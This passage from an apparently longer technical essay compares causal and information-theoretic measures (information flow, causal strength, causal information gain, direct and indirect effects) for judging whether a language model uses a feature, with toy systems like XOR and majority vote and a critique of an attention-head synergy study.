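This is the mutual information between X and Z in an experiment that sets X to each value as often as it naturally occurs. The denominator is the overall distribution of Z in that experiment. If X affects Z and the two have no common cause, setting X has the same result as observing it, and the flow equals the ordinary mutual information. Unlike mutual information, the flow has a direction and ignores common causes. In the diamond, X and Y share 1 bit, but the flow from X to Y is 0.

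The flow from X to Z is also 0. Whether we set X to 0 or 1, Y still copies the coin, so Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Knowing which value we chose therefore gives no information about Z.

We can recover the effect by setting Y too. Ay and Polani call this imposing Y, and they define the flow with Y imposed as

I(X→Z|do(Y)) = Σ_y p(y) Σₓ p(x|do(y)) Σ_z p(z|do(x),do(y)) log₂ [ p(z|do(x),do(y)) / Σₓ′ p(x′|do(y)) p(z|do(x′),do(y)) ]

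Z equals X if we set Y to 0, and the opposite of X if we set Y to 1. In both cases, X determines Z completely, so the flow is 1 bit.

Imposing a variable can also reduce the flow. In another of Ay and Polani's examples, the source consists of two bits. The target copies one directly and receives the other through an intermediate variable. If the bits are independent fair coins, the total flow is 2 bits. Imposing the intermediate variable blocks the indirect route and leaves the direct effect of 1 bit.

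The flow depends on which variable we impose. The formula weights each value of X by p(x|do(y)), the probability that X has that value once we have imposed Y. Imposing Y in the diamond leaves X free to vary, but imposing W fixes X, so the flow from X to Z is then 0. In a language model, imposing the prompt would give a flow of 0 from every feature, whether or not the model uses it. Imposing the rest of the feature's layer avoids this problem, because the parts of the residual stream at one layer don't affect each other.

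Ay and Polani prove that a positive flow requires a path of arrows from source to target that avoids the imposed variables. Such a path doesn't guarantee a positive flow, though. The diamond has an arrow from X to Z, but the flow is 0 when we impose nothing.

### Causal strength

Janzing and colleagues measure the strength of an arrow instead of the effect of a variable. They ask how much the system would change if someone cut the arrow, and they start from five postulates:

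- **P0.** If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without those arrows must still fit the data. That is, once we know a variable's remaining direct causes, the variable must be independent of everything it doesn't itself affect.
- **P1.** If the whole graph is a single arrow from X to Z, its strength is the mutual information of X and Z.
- **P2.** The strength of an arrow depends only on how the target responds to its direct causes and on how often each combination of those causes occurs. It doesn't matter what produces the combinations.
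- **P3.** The strength is at least the conditional mutual information of source and target, given the target's other direct causes.
- **P4.** If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every smaller set within it.

Janzing and colleagues don't claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy these postulates. P1 in particular involves a choice, because they could have replaced mutual information with channel capacity, the highest mutual information that any distribution of X could produce. Suppose that a feature is on for 1% of prompts and the output copies it. The mutual information is 0.08 bits, but the capacity is 1 bit, because someone who switched the feature on half of the time could send a full bit through it. Janzing and colleagues describe the mutual information as the factual influence and the capacity as the potential influence. Factual influence corresponds closely to use,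 and potential influence to control, so a claim of use should rest on factual influence.

One intervention-based measure treats an arrow in a causal graph as a wire from a source X to a target. When the wire is cut, the target still needs an input, so it receives X′, a random value with the same distribution as X but independent of X and everything else. For example, suppose a vaccine often fails in elderly people, who are also keener to get it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection corresponds to handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of who wants them.

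In the notation of the diamond, the distribution of Z after cutting the arrow from X is

P_cut(z|y) = Σₓ′ p(x′) p(z|x′,y)

The causal strength is the relative entropy between the original joint distribution and the one after the cut. Relative entropy, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q), measures how much more surprised we would be on average if we expected Q when the truth was P. Since the cut changes only how Z responds to its causes, the strength simplifies to

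C(X→Z) = Σ p(x,y,z) log₂ [ p(z|x,y) / P_cut(z|y) ]

In the diamond, Z is always 0 before the cut because its two inputs always agree. The cut leaves X, Y and W unchanged, but Z now compares Y with an unrelated coin flip, so it is 0 only half of the time. The strength is therefore log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit.

Theorem 4 of the paper relates causal strength to conditional mutual information. If we multiply and divide the fraction in the last formula by p(z|y), the logarithm splits into two parts, whose averages are

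C(X→Z) = I(X;Z|Y) + D[ P(Z|Y) ‖ P_cut(Z|Y) ]

Conditional mutual information measures how much worse we predict Z when we ignore the arrow. The added term corrects for the difference between ignoring the arrow and cutting it. This term is a relative entropy, so it can't be negative, which means conditional mutual information never overstates causal strength. If X and Y are independent, the term is 0.

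In an example of how the correction works, the earlier layer has two parts, a feature u and a remainder v, and the output copies u.

| How often u matches v | I(u;output\|v) | Correction | Causal strength of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

The causal strength is the same in every row because the correction makes up for the fall in conditional mutual information. If the output copied v instead, the causal strength of u would be 0 in every row. In the last row, we can calculate the correction only if we know how the output responds when u and v differ.

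The strengths of individual arrows don't add up to the strength of the set. In one of Janzing and colleagues' examples, a receiver takes a majority vote over several copies of a message. With three copies, cutting one arrow never changes the result, because the other two copies outvote the false input. Each arrow therefore has a strength of 0, but the three together have a strength of 1 bit. A researcher who tests a redundant model's components one at a time could conclude that none of them matters. In the diamond, the individual strengths add up to more than the strength of the set, since each arrow into Z has a strength of 1 bit and so does the pair.

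### Shuffling a feature across prompts

Janzing and colleagues also explain how to simulate a cut with data. We record the source, the target and the target's other causes in many samples, then shuffle the source's values across the samples and recompute the target in each. For four runs of the diamond, one possible shuffle gives the following.

| Run | X | Y | Z | Shuffled X | Recomputed Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
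| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Shuffling keeps the overall frequency of each value of X but breaks the connection between X and Y. The recomputed Z is 1 in half of the runs for each value of Y, as the definition of the cut requires.

Recomputing the target requires its equation and the value of any random noise in each sample, and Janzing and colleagues have to estimate both from data. They then estimate the relative entropy between the original and recomputed samples. In their simulations, this estimate was significantly biased for some arrows.

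In a language model, the same steps amount to activation patching with randomly chosen prompts. Each sample is a prompt, the source is a feature, and the target's other causes are the rest of the layer at all token positions. We shuffle the feature by replacing its value on each prompt with its value on another, randomly chosen prompt. We then recompute the target by running the later layers, so we don't have to estimate an equation.

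We don't have to estimate a relative entropy from samples either, because the network gives the full distribution over next tokens. Let pᵢ be this distribution on prompt i in an ordinary run, and let qᵢ be the average of the distributions we get when we replace the feature's value with its values from the other prompts. The causal strength of the feature is the average of D(pᵢ‖qᵢ) over the prompts. This is close to the average U that we used to define a claim of use, with the alternative values f′ drawn from the same prompts.

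To calculate causal strength, we average the output distributions of the patched runs before computing the relative entropy, and this order affects the result. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering "yes" and otherwise answers "no". Patching in the feature from half of the other prompts leaves this chance at 90%, and patching it in from the other half reduces it to 10%. The average chance after patching is 50%. The relative entropy between the original distribution and this average is 0.53 bits, which is this prompt's contribution to the causal strength. If we computed the relative entropy for each patched run first, we would get 0 bits for half of the runs and 2.54 for the rest, or 1.27 on average. This number also describes the effect of patching, but it is not the prompt's contribution to the causal strength.

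Patching matches cutting an arrow only if we treat all the later layers as a single target. If the targets are two separate attention heads, cutting both arrows requires shuffling the feature's values separately for each head, whereas overwriting the feature in the residual stream gives both heads the same wrong value.

A similar point applies to patching several features together. If we replaced both X and Y in the diamond with their values from one other run, they would still match and Z would still be 0. Janzing and colleagues therefore give every cut arrow its own independent copy. Otherwise the pair of arrows would have a strength of 0 although each has a strength of 1 bit alone, which would violate P4. (Shuffled features can also create combinations of activations that no prompt produces, which raises the separate question of how far to trust the results.)

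### Causal information gain

Someone who wants to control an outcome may ask how much more certain it becomes when they set a variable, compared with leaving the system alone. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, define a measure for this purpose. It requires an intervention protocol, X′, which specifies how often the researcher sets X to each value. The causal entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about Z after the researcher sets X, and the causal information gain is the reduction from Z's ordinary entropy:

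H_c(Z|do(X∼X′)) = Σₓ p(X′=x) H(Z|do(x))

I_c(Z|do(X∼X′)) = H(Z) − H_c(Z|do(X∼X′))

They generalise an earlier proposal by the philosopher Paul Griffiths and colleagues, who gave every possible setting of X equal weight.

The main example is an ice-cream shop whose sales are low, medium or high, depending on the weather and on whether the shop advertises. The weather also affects how many people wear shorts. Sales have an entropy of 1.41 bits. The number of people in shorts has 0.56 bits of mutual information with sales, compared with 0.41 for advertising, so shorts predict sales better. But the causal information gain is 0 for shorts and 0.41 bits for advertising, so an owner who wants to control sales should advertise rather than hand out shorts.

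In the diamond, Z is always 0, so its ordinary entropy is 0 bits. Once we set X to either value, Z depends on whether the coin matches that value, and its entropy is 1 bit. The causal information gain is therefore 0 − 1 = −1 bit under any protocol.

The negative value means that Z is harder to predict after we set X than if we had done nothing, even though we know which value we chose. Z was predictable because X and Y agreed, and setting X independently of Y ends that agreement. The negative value doesn't mean that X has less than no effect or that it pushes Z in an opposite direction.

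We can make this more precise by comparing the gain with the information flow. If the protocol uses each value of X as often as it naturally occurs, then

gain = flow − (entropy of Z when X is set at random − ordinary entropy of Z)

The flow compares different settings of X with each other, while the gain compares them with an undisturbed system. In the diamond, both settings of X have the same effect on Z, so the flow is 0. But either setting adds 1 bit of entropy to Z, so the gain is −1 bit.

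| Measure of X's effect on Z | What it compares | Value in the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow, nothing else imposed | Z under one setting of X and under a random setting | 0 bits |
| Information flow, Y imposed | The same, with Y also set to a known value | 1 bit |
| Causal strength | Z in ordinary runs and after shuffling X, for the same Y | 1 bit |
| Causal information gain | The entropy of Z in ordinary runs and after setting X | −1 bit |

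A negative gain is still evidence of an effect. Simoes and colleagues prove that whenever the gain differs from 0, some setting of X changes the distribution of Z. The gain therefore shows an effect in the diamond that the flow shows only when we impose Y.

Causal information gain can be negative even when X and Z have no common cause. In an example from *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024), Z is always 0 when X is 0 and is a fair coin flip when X is 1. X is naturally 1 in 10% of cases, so Z is 1 in 5% of cases and has an entropy of 0.29 bits. (The paper gives 2.04 bits, which is impossible for a binary variable, but its conclusion holds with the corrected value.) If the protocol sets X to 1 half the time, the causal entropy is 0.5 bits and the gain is −0.21 bits. If the protocol uses the natural frequencies instead, the gain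 is 0.19 bits, the same as the mutual information. Researchers should therefore report the protocol along with the gain.

The gain can also increase with distance from the source, which mutual information cannot do along a chain of causes. In an example from Simoes and colleagues, X is a fair coin and a later variable has three possible values. If X is heads, the later variable is equally likely to take its first or second value, and if X is tails, it takes the third. A final variable records only whether the value was the third. If the protocol always sets X to heads, the entropy of the three-valued variable falls from 1.5 bits to 1, a gain of 0.5 bits, while that of the final variable falls from 1 bit to 0, a gain of 1 bit. Setting a feature could likewise determine a model's final answer while leaving the intermediate activations uncertain.

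In *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, the same researchers (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) use the gain to simplify a set of variables X. They look for a summary T that keeps as little information about X as possible while preserving a chosen amount of control over an outcome Y. To find it, they minimise I(X;T) − β I_c(Y|do(T)), where a larger β gives more weight to control and less to simplicity.

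### The effect of a single value

All three measures usually average over the values of X, which can hide large effects of rare values. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lottery. Winning changes how much people spend, but so few people win that the mutual information between winning and spending is close to zero. If one person in a million wins, the mutual information can't exceed about 0.00002 bits. The same would be true of a feature that changes a model's behaviour completely but is active on only one prompt in a million.

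They therefore define the total effect of a specific value x as

D( p(Z|do(x)) ‖ Σₓ′ p(x′) p(Z|do(x′)) )

which measures how far setting X to x moves the distribution of Z from the one that results when X takes random values with their natural frequencies. If winning always led to a level of spending that nobody else reached, the effect of winning would be log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits.

Schamberg and colleagues use relative entropy because a difference in entropies can be zero even when the effect is large. In one of their examples, X is 1 with probability 1/7. The probability that Z is 1 is 10% if X is 0 and 80% if X is 1, or 20% overall. Setting X to 1 thus raises this probability from 20% to 80%, but the entropy of Z is 0.72 bits in both cases. The causal information gain would therefore be 0 under a protocol that always sets X to 1, while their measure gives 1.2 bits.

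They prove that the average of these total effects equals Ay and Polani's information flow with nothing imposed. If we also hold Y at a specific value, we get what they call a controlled direct effect. Averaging these direct effects gives either the flow with Y imposed or the causal strength, depending on the weights. The flow weights each pair of X and Y values by the product of their separate frequencies, as if X and Y were independent, while causal strength weights each pair by how often it occurs without intervention.

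In the diamond, the controlled direct effect is 1 bit for every pair, so the weights make no difference. They matter in Ay and Polani's system where the output copies u if u and v agree and is a coin flip if they disagree. The effect is 0.42 bits for each agreeing pair and 0.21 bits for each disagreeing pair. The flow weights the four pairs equally, which gives the 0.31 bits we calculated earlier. Since u and v always agree in ordinary operation, causal strength counts only the agreeing pairs and is 0.42 bits. For a claim about what a model does on its usual prompts, the natural weights seem more suitable. The controlled direct effect for a prompt's own combination also equals the term D(pᵢ‖qᵢ) from the shuffling procedure, so we can look at the effect on individual prompts before averaging.

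Researchers sometimes want to separate the routes by which a variable affects an outcome. In a standard example, a birth control pill is suspected of raising the risk of thrombosis directly while lowering it by preventing pregnancy, which carries its own risk of thrombosis. For the natural direct effect of a specific value x, Schamberg and colleagues let the intermediate variable respond to x but give the direct route a random value of X. For the natural indirect effect, they do the reverse. Each effect is the relative entropy between the outcome's distribution under do(x) and its distribution under the corresponding mixed condition.

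The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. In the diamond, W affects Z through both X and Y. Setting W to 0 or 1 always leaves Z at 0, so the total effect of W is 0. But if only the route through X receives a random value, X and Y no longer always match, and the effect is 1 bit. The same is true of the route through Y. The two effects cancel, but relative entropies can't be negative, so the measure can't give them opposite signs. In a language model, a feature might promote an answer through the residual stream and suppress it through a later attention head, with no total effect on the output.

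### Dividing up the information that is already there

The measures so far evaluate what would happen under an intervention. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2021) instead uses knowledge of the mechanism to divide the observed mutual information among its causes. Suppose again that the output copies u, and that v always equals u. Together, u and v give 1 bit about the output, which we can split into the information from v and the further information from u once we know v. The usual formulas assign 1 bit to v and 0 bits to u, although v has no effect on the output.

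Ay attributes this to a "ghost channel". The usual calculation uses the probability of the output given v, as though a mechanism turned v into the output. To correct this, Ay groups all values of v that have the same effect on the output in the real mechanism, whatever the value of u. Here, the mechanism ignores v, so both values of v belong to one group and v contributes 0 bits. u then contributes the full bit, and the total is unchanged.

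This method's total is always the observed mutual information, so it assigns 0 bits to both X and Y in the diamond, where Z never varies. It can also reduce to the usual formulas if a mechanism responds to every small difference in its inputs. The later layers of a language model probably respond at least slightly to almost any change in the rest of a layer, so each of Ay's groups would contain only one state and the correction would disappear.

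Another later measure separates the information a variable adds from the information it inherits. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, use the example of a train that arrives late partly because it waited for another late train. Its intrinsic contribution to later delays is only the delay it added itself. To calculate this, they express the outcome in terms of the random noise entering at each variable. The activations in an ordinary forward pass have no noise of their own, so by this measure every feature contributes 0 bits, and the entire contribution comes from the prompt and the random draws that select the tokens.

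## Which failures of transfer entropy do intervention-based measures avoid?

Setting a variable instead of observing it corrects two of transfer entropy's errors. Transfer entropy is positive when two processes merely share a cause, and it is zero when each process copies the other. Interventions don't determine how to divide a joint effect, however. When a target depends on the combination of two fair coins, intervention-based measures attribute either none or all of the effect to each coin.

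### Seven small systems

The measures are easiest to compare in systems built from fair coin flips, where each measure equals either 0 or 1 bit. X is the source in every system.

- Common cause: W is a new coin flip at every step. X copies it after one step and the target after two, and X has no effect on the target.
- Mutual copying: X and the target copy each other's last state.
- Indirect influence: X is a new coin flip at every step, Z copies X, and the target copies Z.
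- Synergy credited to one source: the target is the XOR of X's last state and its own.
- Synergy missed: the target is the XOR of the last states of X and Y, both new coin flips at every step.
- Redundancy, one real cause: X and V copy the same coin flip, and the target copies X and ignores V.
- Redundancy, majority vote: X and two other variables copy the same coin flip, and the target takes the value that most of the three have.

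| System | Transfer entropy | Causation entropy | Information flow, nothing imposed | Information flow, other causes imposed | Causal strength | Causal information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 1 | 0 (1 if W is hidden) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual copying | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Indirect influence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Synergy credited to one source | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
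| Synergy missed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Redundancy, one real cause | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundancy, majority vote | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Causation entropy conditions on every other process in the system, and equals transfer entropy when the system has only two processes. "Other causes imposed" means we also set the target's other direct causes, if it has any. Causal strength is the strength of the direct arrow from X to the target, and is 0 if there is no such arrow.

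Causal strength and the flow with other causes imposed agree in every row because both measure X's direct effect. The flow with nothing imposed and causal information gain, which both measure X's total effect when we leave everything else alone, also agree in every row. The agreement depends on the coins being fair, and it fails in some of the systems below.

In the row for indirect influence, changing X changes the target only indirectly, so the correct value is 1 bit for the total effect and 0 bits for the direct effect. Transfer entropy is misleading here only if someone reads it as a measure of the direct effect.

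We can't easily use causal strength to measure a total effect. If we cut both arrows on the route from X to the target, the strength is 2 bits, although the target has an entropy of only 1 bit. Schamberg and colleagues give a more serious objection, using the example of the birth control pill, which has opposite direct and indirect effects on thrombosis. If the two effects cancel exactly, taking the pill doesn't change the risk, but postulate P4 still requires the set of arrows to have positive strength.

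### Common causes and copies

In the system with a common cause, X predicts the target because both copy W. If we set X by an independent coin flip, X no longer contains information about W, and the dependence disappears. Causation entropy also gives 0, but only if we have recorded W, whereas intervening on X works even if we don't know that W exists.

In a language model, we always have the prompt, so a hidden common cause is less of a worry than redundancy. In the system where the target copies X and ignores V, transfer entropy is 1 bit from each, since each predicts the target perfectly. Causation entropy is 0 from both, since each adds nothing once we know the other. All the intervention-based measures give 1 bit for X and 0 for V. Features in a real layer are similarly redundant, because the rest of the layer almost always determines them.

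Interventions also reveal the influence in the mutual copying system, where transfer entropy is 0. Janzing and colleagues admit that this example is "somewhat unfair" to transfer entropy, since no records could distinguish copying from inverting. They therefore change the example so that each copy is sometimes wrong, which makes the two cases distinguishable from the records. We can use their formulas to calculate both measures at different error rates.

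| Chance of a copying error | Transfer entropy | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

As the copying becomes more reliable, X has more influence on the target, but transfer entropy eventually falls because the target's state two steps earlier, which X copied, becomes an almost perfect substitute for X. So transfer entropy can be badly wrong even when the data contain enough information for a better answer.

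In a version with continuous variables, transfer entropy stays at about 0.5 bits as the noise shrinks, while causal strength grows without limit, reaching 10 bits when the noise has a standard deviation about a thousandth of the variable's own. However, in simulations by Janzing and colleagues, estimates of causal strength had large errors once the noise's standard deviation fell below about a sixtieth of the variable's.

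Even with interventions, we can get the copying case wrong by imposing too much. Ay and Polani give a flow of 1 bit with the target's entire past imposed, but their formula gives this value only if that past is one step long. If we impose two steps, we also fix the source X, because X copied the earlier step. X then can't convey any information, so the flow is 0. The table lists 1 bit because the target's own past isn't a direct cause of its next state, so we impose nothing.

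Some researchers will still prefer transfer entropy because they want to know where new information arrives. In the cellular automaton that Lizier and Prokopenko studied, only transfer entropy distinguished the gliders from the repeating background, because information flow between neighbouring cells was about as high in both. They recommend first using information flow to establish which cells affect a given cell, then measuring transfer entropy from those cells.

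### Does information flow share the fault?

James and colleagues end their critique of transfer entropy by conjecturing that Ay and Polani's measure has the same fault of treating a relationship among three or more variables as one between two. They don't test this, but their three-process example, in which Z is the XOR of X and Y, provides a simple test.

As in the diamond, setting X alone gives no information about Z. The flow from X with nothing else imposed is therefore 0 bits, and so is the flow from Y. Someone who relied on these values would conclude that nothing affects Z, just as they would if they relied on transfer entropy.

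If we also impose the other input, the flow is 1 bit from each of X and Y. As with causation entropy, these flows add up to 2 bits, even though Z has only 1 bit of entropy.

The conjecture is correct for this case. X and Y are independent and have no common cause, so setting them gives the same probabilities as observing them. The flow with nothing imposed is then the mutual information, and the flow with Y imposed is the conditional mutual information. The conditional mutual information is the sum of X's unique information and the synergy, whether we observe or intervene.

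This fault matters if we want to say how much of the effect belongs to each source, but much less if we only want to show that Z uses X. With Y held fixed, changing X always changes Z, so Z does use X. The value of 1 bit correctly reflects that use, but it isn't X's share of a total.

Causal strength has the same limitation. As in the diamond, each arrow into Z has a strength of 1 bit, and so does the pair. Cutting one arrow already makes Z a coin flip that the remaining input can't predict, so cutting the other has no further effect.

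With other inputs, the pair can be weaker than a single arrow. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, the two inputs of the XOR are always equal. If both are 1 10% of the time, each arrow has a strength of 0.47 bits and the pair has a strength of 0.29 bits. Strength can also exceed the information available at the source. If ten variables each copy the same coin flip, the ten arrows from the coin have a combined strength of 10 bits. We therefore can't treat these values as amounts of a substance that divides and recombines. Ay and Polani compare information flow to a river, but they note that flows of information don't add up as flows of water do.

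Causal information gain is 0 bits for X or Y alone, but 1 bit if we set both. Simoes and colleagues also define a conditional version, in which we set one variable and then observe another. If we set X and then observe Y, no uncertainty about Z remains, whereas observing Y alone leaves 1 bit. The conditional gain is therefore 1 bit for X, and it is also 1 bit for Y, so this version detects the influence but counts it twice.

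The gain can also miss an effect because different distributions can have the same entropy. We have seen this for a single setting of a variable, but in an example from Simoes and colleagues it happens under every intervention protocol. Suppose M is 1 on 10% of prompts, a feature X matches M on 90% of prompts, and the output is 1 whenever X and M match. The output is then 1 on 90% of prompts. It is still 1 on 90% if we set X to 0, but on only 10% if we set X to 1. The entropy is 0.47 bits in all three cases, so the gain is 0 under every protocol. The information flow with nothing imposed is 0.33 bits, which does show the effect.

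### Measuring the joint effect separately

We can isolate a joint effect by setting the sources both separately and together. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) does this with "effective information", the mutual information between a source and a target when an experimenter sets the source to each of its values equally often. If the experimenter sets two sources independently of each other, they have no redundancy, and the remaining parts follow directly:

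unique information of source 1 = effect of setting source 1

unique information of source 2 = effect of setting source 2

synergy = effect of setting both − effect of setting source 1 − effect of setting source 2

For the XOR, this gives 0 bits of unique information for each source and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit of synergy, the answer James and colleagues wanted.

The method also defines the part that partial information decomposition leaves undefined, but only if we assume that independent sources can't be redundant. A common definition of redundancy, discussed earlier, conflicts with this assumption.

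However, setting the sources independently destroys any redundancy they had in ordinary operation. In the majority vote, the other two copies normally outvote X. If we set all three copies independently, the other two disagree half of the time and X decides the vote, so its effective information is 0.19 bits. This value correctly describes what the voting mechanism can do, but not what X does when the system runs normally.

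In the same system, causal strength is 0 for one arrow, 0.42 bits for two and 1 bit for all three. Interventions therefore don't solve the redundancy problem unless we also apply them to groups of arrows.

### Objections to information flow

Janzing and colleagues argue that information flow is unsatisfactory whether or not we also intervene on other variables. Their main example is again an XOR. Let v be a fair coin and u a copy of v that is wrong 10% of the time. The output is the XOR of u and v, so it is 1 only when the copy is wrong.

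If we impose no other variable, the information flow from u to the output is 0 bits, because the output's two values are equally likely whether we set u to 0 or to 1. But given v, u and the output have 0.47 bits of mutual information, and postulate P3 requires the causal strength to be at least that large.

With v imposed, the flow depends on whether u is a copy of v or v is a copy of u. In the first case, u varies only through its copying errors, and the flow is 0.47 bits. In the second, u still varies freely, and the flow is 1 bit. Both cases have the same joint distribution and the same rule for the output, so under postulate P2 the strength should also be the same, and causal strength is 1 bit in both.

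The difference becomes extreme when u copies v without errors. The flow with v imposed is then 0 bits, but the link from u still matters, because without it the XOR would not give 0 for both values of v.

The objection to imposing v is weaker for a language model if u is a feature and v is the rest of the same layer. Imposing v then leaves u free to vary, so the flow in the example is 1 bit. The objection to imposing nothing still applies in full, because it doesn't depend on how u and v are related.

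Janzing and colleagues don't treat these objections as decisive, because the best way to quantify an influence can depend on the purpose. Someone who can adjust only one setting of a machine may reasonably want the flow with nothing imposed, which would be 0 for either input of the XOR. Causal strength is better suited to claims that a model uses a feature, because those claims concern what happens on each prompt when the feature changes and the rest of the layer stays as it was.

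Schamberg and colleagues object that both measures give an average, in bits, over all values of a variable. The question such an average answers is harder to state than a question about a specific change, such as how much winning the lottery raises monthly spending.

### Actual and potential influence

All of these measures require us to choose how often the source takes each of its values. We can use the frequencies that occur naturally, or look for the values that have the largest effect. The results can differ enough to reverse a ranking.

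*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) takes the second approach. Its measure is the largest difference that setting a variable to one value rather than another could make to the average outcome. Jansma describes this as the variable's maximal causal power, as distinct from its effect. The following table compares this measure with two that use natural frequencies, for the XOR of two independent inputs.

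| How often each input is 1 | Information flow from one input, nothing imposed (bits) | Causal strength of one arrow (bits) | Largest change in the chance of a 1 from setting one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.98 |

When both inputs are nearly always 0, the output is too, and setting either input to 1 almost guarantees an output of 1. Each input's potential influence is therefore close to its maximum, but its actual influence is small because the inputs rarely change.

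The table also shows that the XOR's misleading zeros depend on perfectly fair coins. With any other frequency, the flow with nothing imposed is above zero. Jansma divides causal power into unique, redundant and synergistic parts, which also change with the input frequencies. With fair coins, the XOR is wholly synergistic, since nobody can influence the output without controlling both inputs. When each input is 1 only 1% of the time, 0.98 of the power is redundant, because either input is enough to change the output, and 0.02 is synergistic. "Synergy" in this sense depends on the inputs as well as the mechanism.

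Janzing and colleagues prefer natural frequencies to channel capacity partly because capacity can depend on values that rarely or never occur, and the effects of those values are difficult to estimate from limited observations. This difficulty doesn't arise in a neural network, where a researcher can set any value and run the remaining layers.

But a better reason to prefer natural frequencies for claims of use is that capacity can be high for a feature that has no effect on real prompts. The feature described earlier ranges from 0 to 3 on real prompts, while the later layer that reads it responds only above 10. Its causal strength is 0, but its capacity could be 1 bit, because someone could determine a yes-or-no answer by setting it to 0 half of the time and to 12 the other half.

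A low causal strength can also come from the choice of prompts. Suppose a feature determines the model's answer and is active on 1% of ordinary conversations but on half of the prompts in a safety test. Its causal strength is 0.08 bits on the conversations and 1 bit on the test, although the mechanism is the same. Researchers should therefore report how often the feature was active alongside its causal strength. If they care about rare but serious behaviour, they should measure causal strength on prompts where that behaviour could occur.

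### Ranking attention heads by synergy

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues first ranked attention heads by observation and then damaged or retrained them, and these two steps support different claims.

To rank the heads, they calculated how much information the state of each pair of heads at one token gives about the pair's state at the next. They then calculated how much of this information is synergistic at both tokens and how much is redundant at both. They averaged each amount over all the pairs a head belongs to, ranked the heads on each average, and took the difference between each head's two ranks. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks, or "experts", they ranked the experts instead.

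The ranking is evidence of an association in how strongly pairs of heads are active over time. These calculations use the heads' own later activity as the target, so even a correct synergy value doesn't show whether the heads affect the model's output.

As the researchers removed more heads, they measured the relative entropy between the intact and damaged models' next-token distributions, averaged over an answer. Both models received the intact model's text as input, so small differences couldn't accumulate over the answer. In all four models, removing the most synergistic heads first had a larger effect than removing heads in random order.

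This is evidence that the highly ranked heads, as a group, have more control over the output than randomly chosen heads do. The measurement resembles the causal strength of a group of arrows, but removing a head doesn't replace its output with one it produces on other prompts, so the result is closer to a measure of control than of use.

It also doesn't show that the heads affect the output synergistically. For that, we would need to compare removing heads one at a time with removing them together. In the XOR, cutting one arrow does all of the damage. In the majority vote, cutting one arrow does no damage, and cutting all three does 1 bit of damage. Removing more and more heads in a fixed order would produce a large effect in both systems, so it can't distinguish them.

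Accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell least when the researchers added noise to the most redundant heads. This fits their prediction that redundant components have backups and synergistic ones don't. To rule out the effect of layer position, they would need to choose the random heads from the same layers as the synergistic ones.

Finally, they trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the most synergistic half gave higher accuracy on MATH than training a random half or the most redundant half. The average advantage over the random half was about 1.4 standard deviations, with five runs of each kind. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. These experiments show where further training is most effective, but not what the original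 model was using, because a head that contributed little before could still be a good one to train.

Riedl and Rosas are right that their interventions make the finding about synergistic heads causal, but describing the heads as "causally necessary for capabilities that demand integration" goes further than the evidence. The noise experiment used a single benchmark, so it doesn't show that the damage is specific to tasks that require integration. Riedl and Rosas also point out that their ranking includes only synergy between pairs.

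## How far can interventions on a language model be trusted?

The interventional measures assume that a researcher can set one feature without changing anything else in the layer. But it is hard to know whether the overwritten numbers contain the whole feature and nothing else, and whether the unedited model ever enters a state like the one the edit creates.

### The usual procedures

Researchers erase a property by finding the directions a probe uses to predict it and removing them from the activations. They ablate a feature by replacing it with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt. Suppose a feature is 0 on half of all prompts and 4 on the rest. Replacing it with zero gives every prompt the value that the first half already has. Replacing it with its average gives 2, which no prompt produces. Only a value from another prompt is certain to be one that the feature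 naturally takes.

Activation patching usually starts from two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The keys near the cabinet" and "The key near the cabinet". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the second, replacing one activation with the stored one and letting the later layers recompute. If the model's preference for "are" over "is" is 3 on the first prompt, −1 on the second and 2 after patching, the patch recovers (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 75% of the difference.

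These procedures and steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, test different claims.

| Procedure | Claim it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing what a probe reads | Control, and use only if the erased state resembles natural ones | Whether copies of the property remain |
| Replacing with zero or the average | Control, and use only if real prompts produce that value | Whether the effect comes from an unnatural value |
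| Replacing with another prompt's value | Use | Whether the new value ever occurs with the rest of the layer |
| Patching a whole activation | Use of something at that position | Which feature is responsible |
| Steering | Control | Whether natural differences have the same effect |

None of these procedures tests what a feature means.

### Amnesic probing

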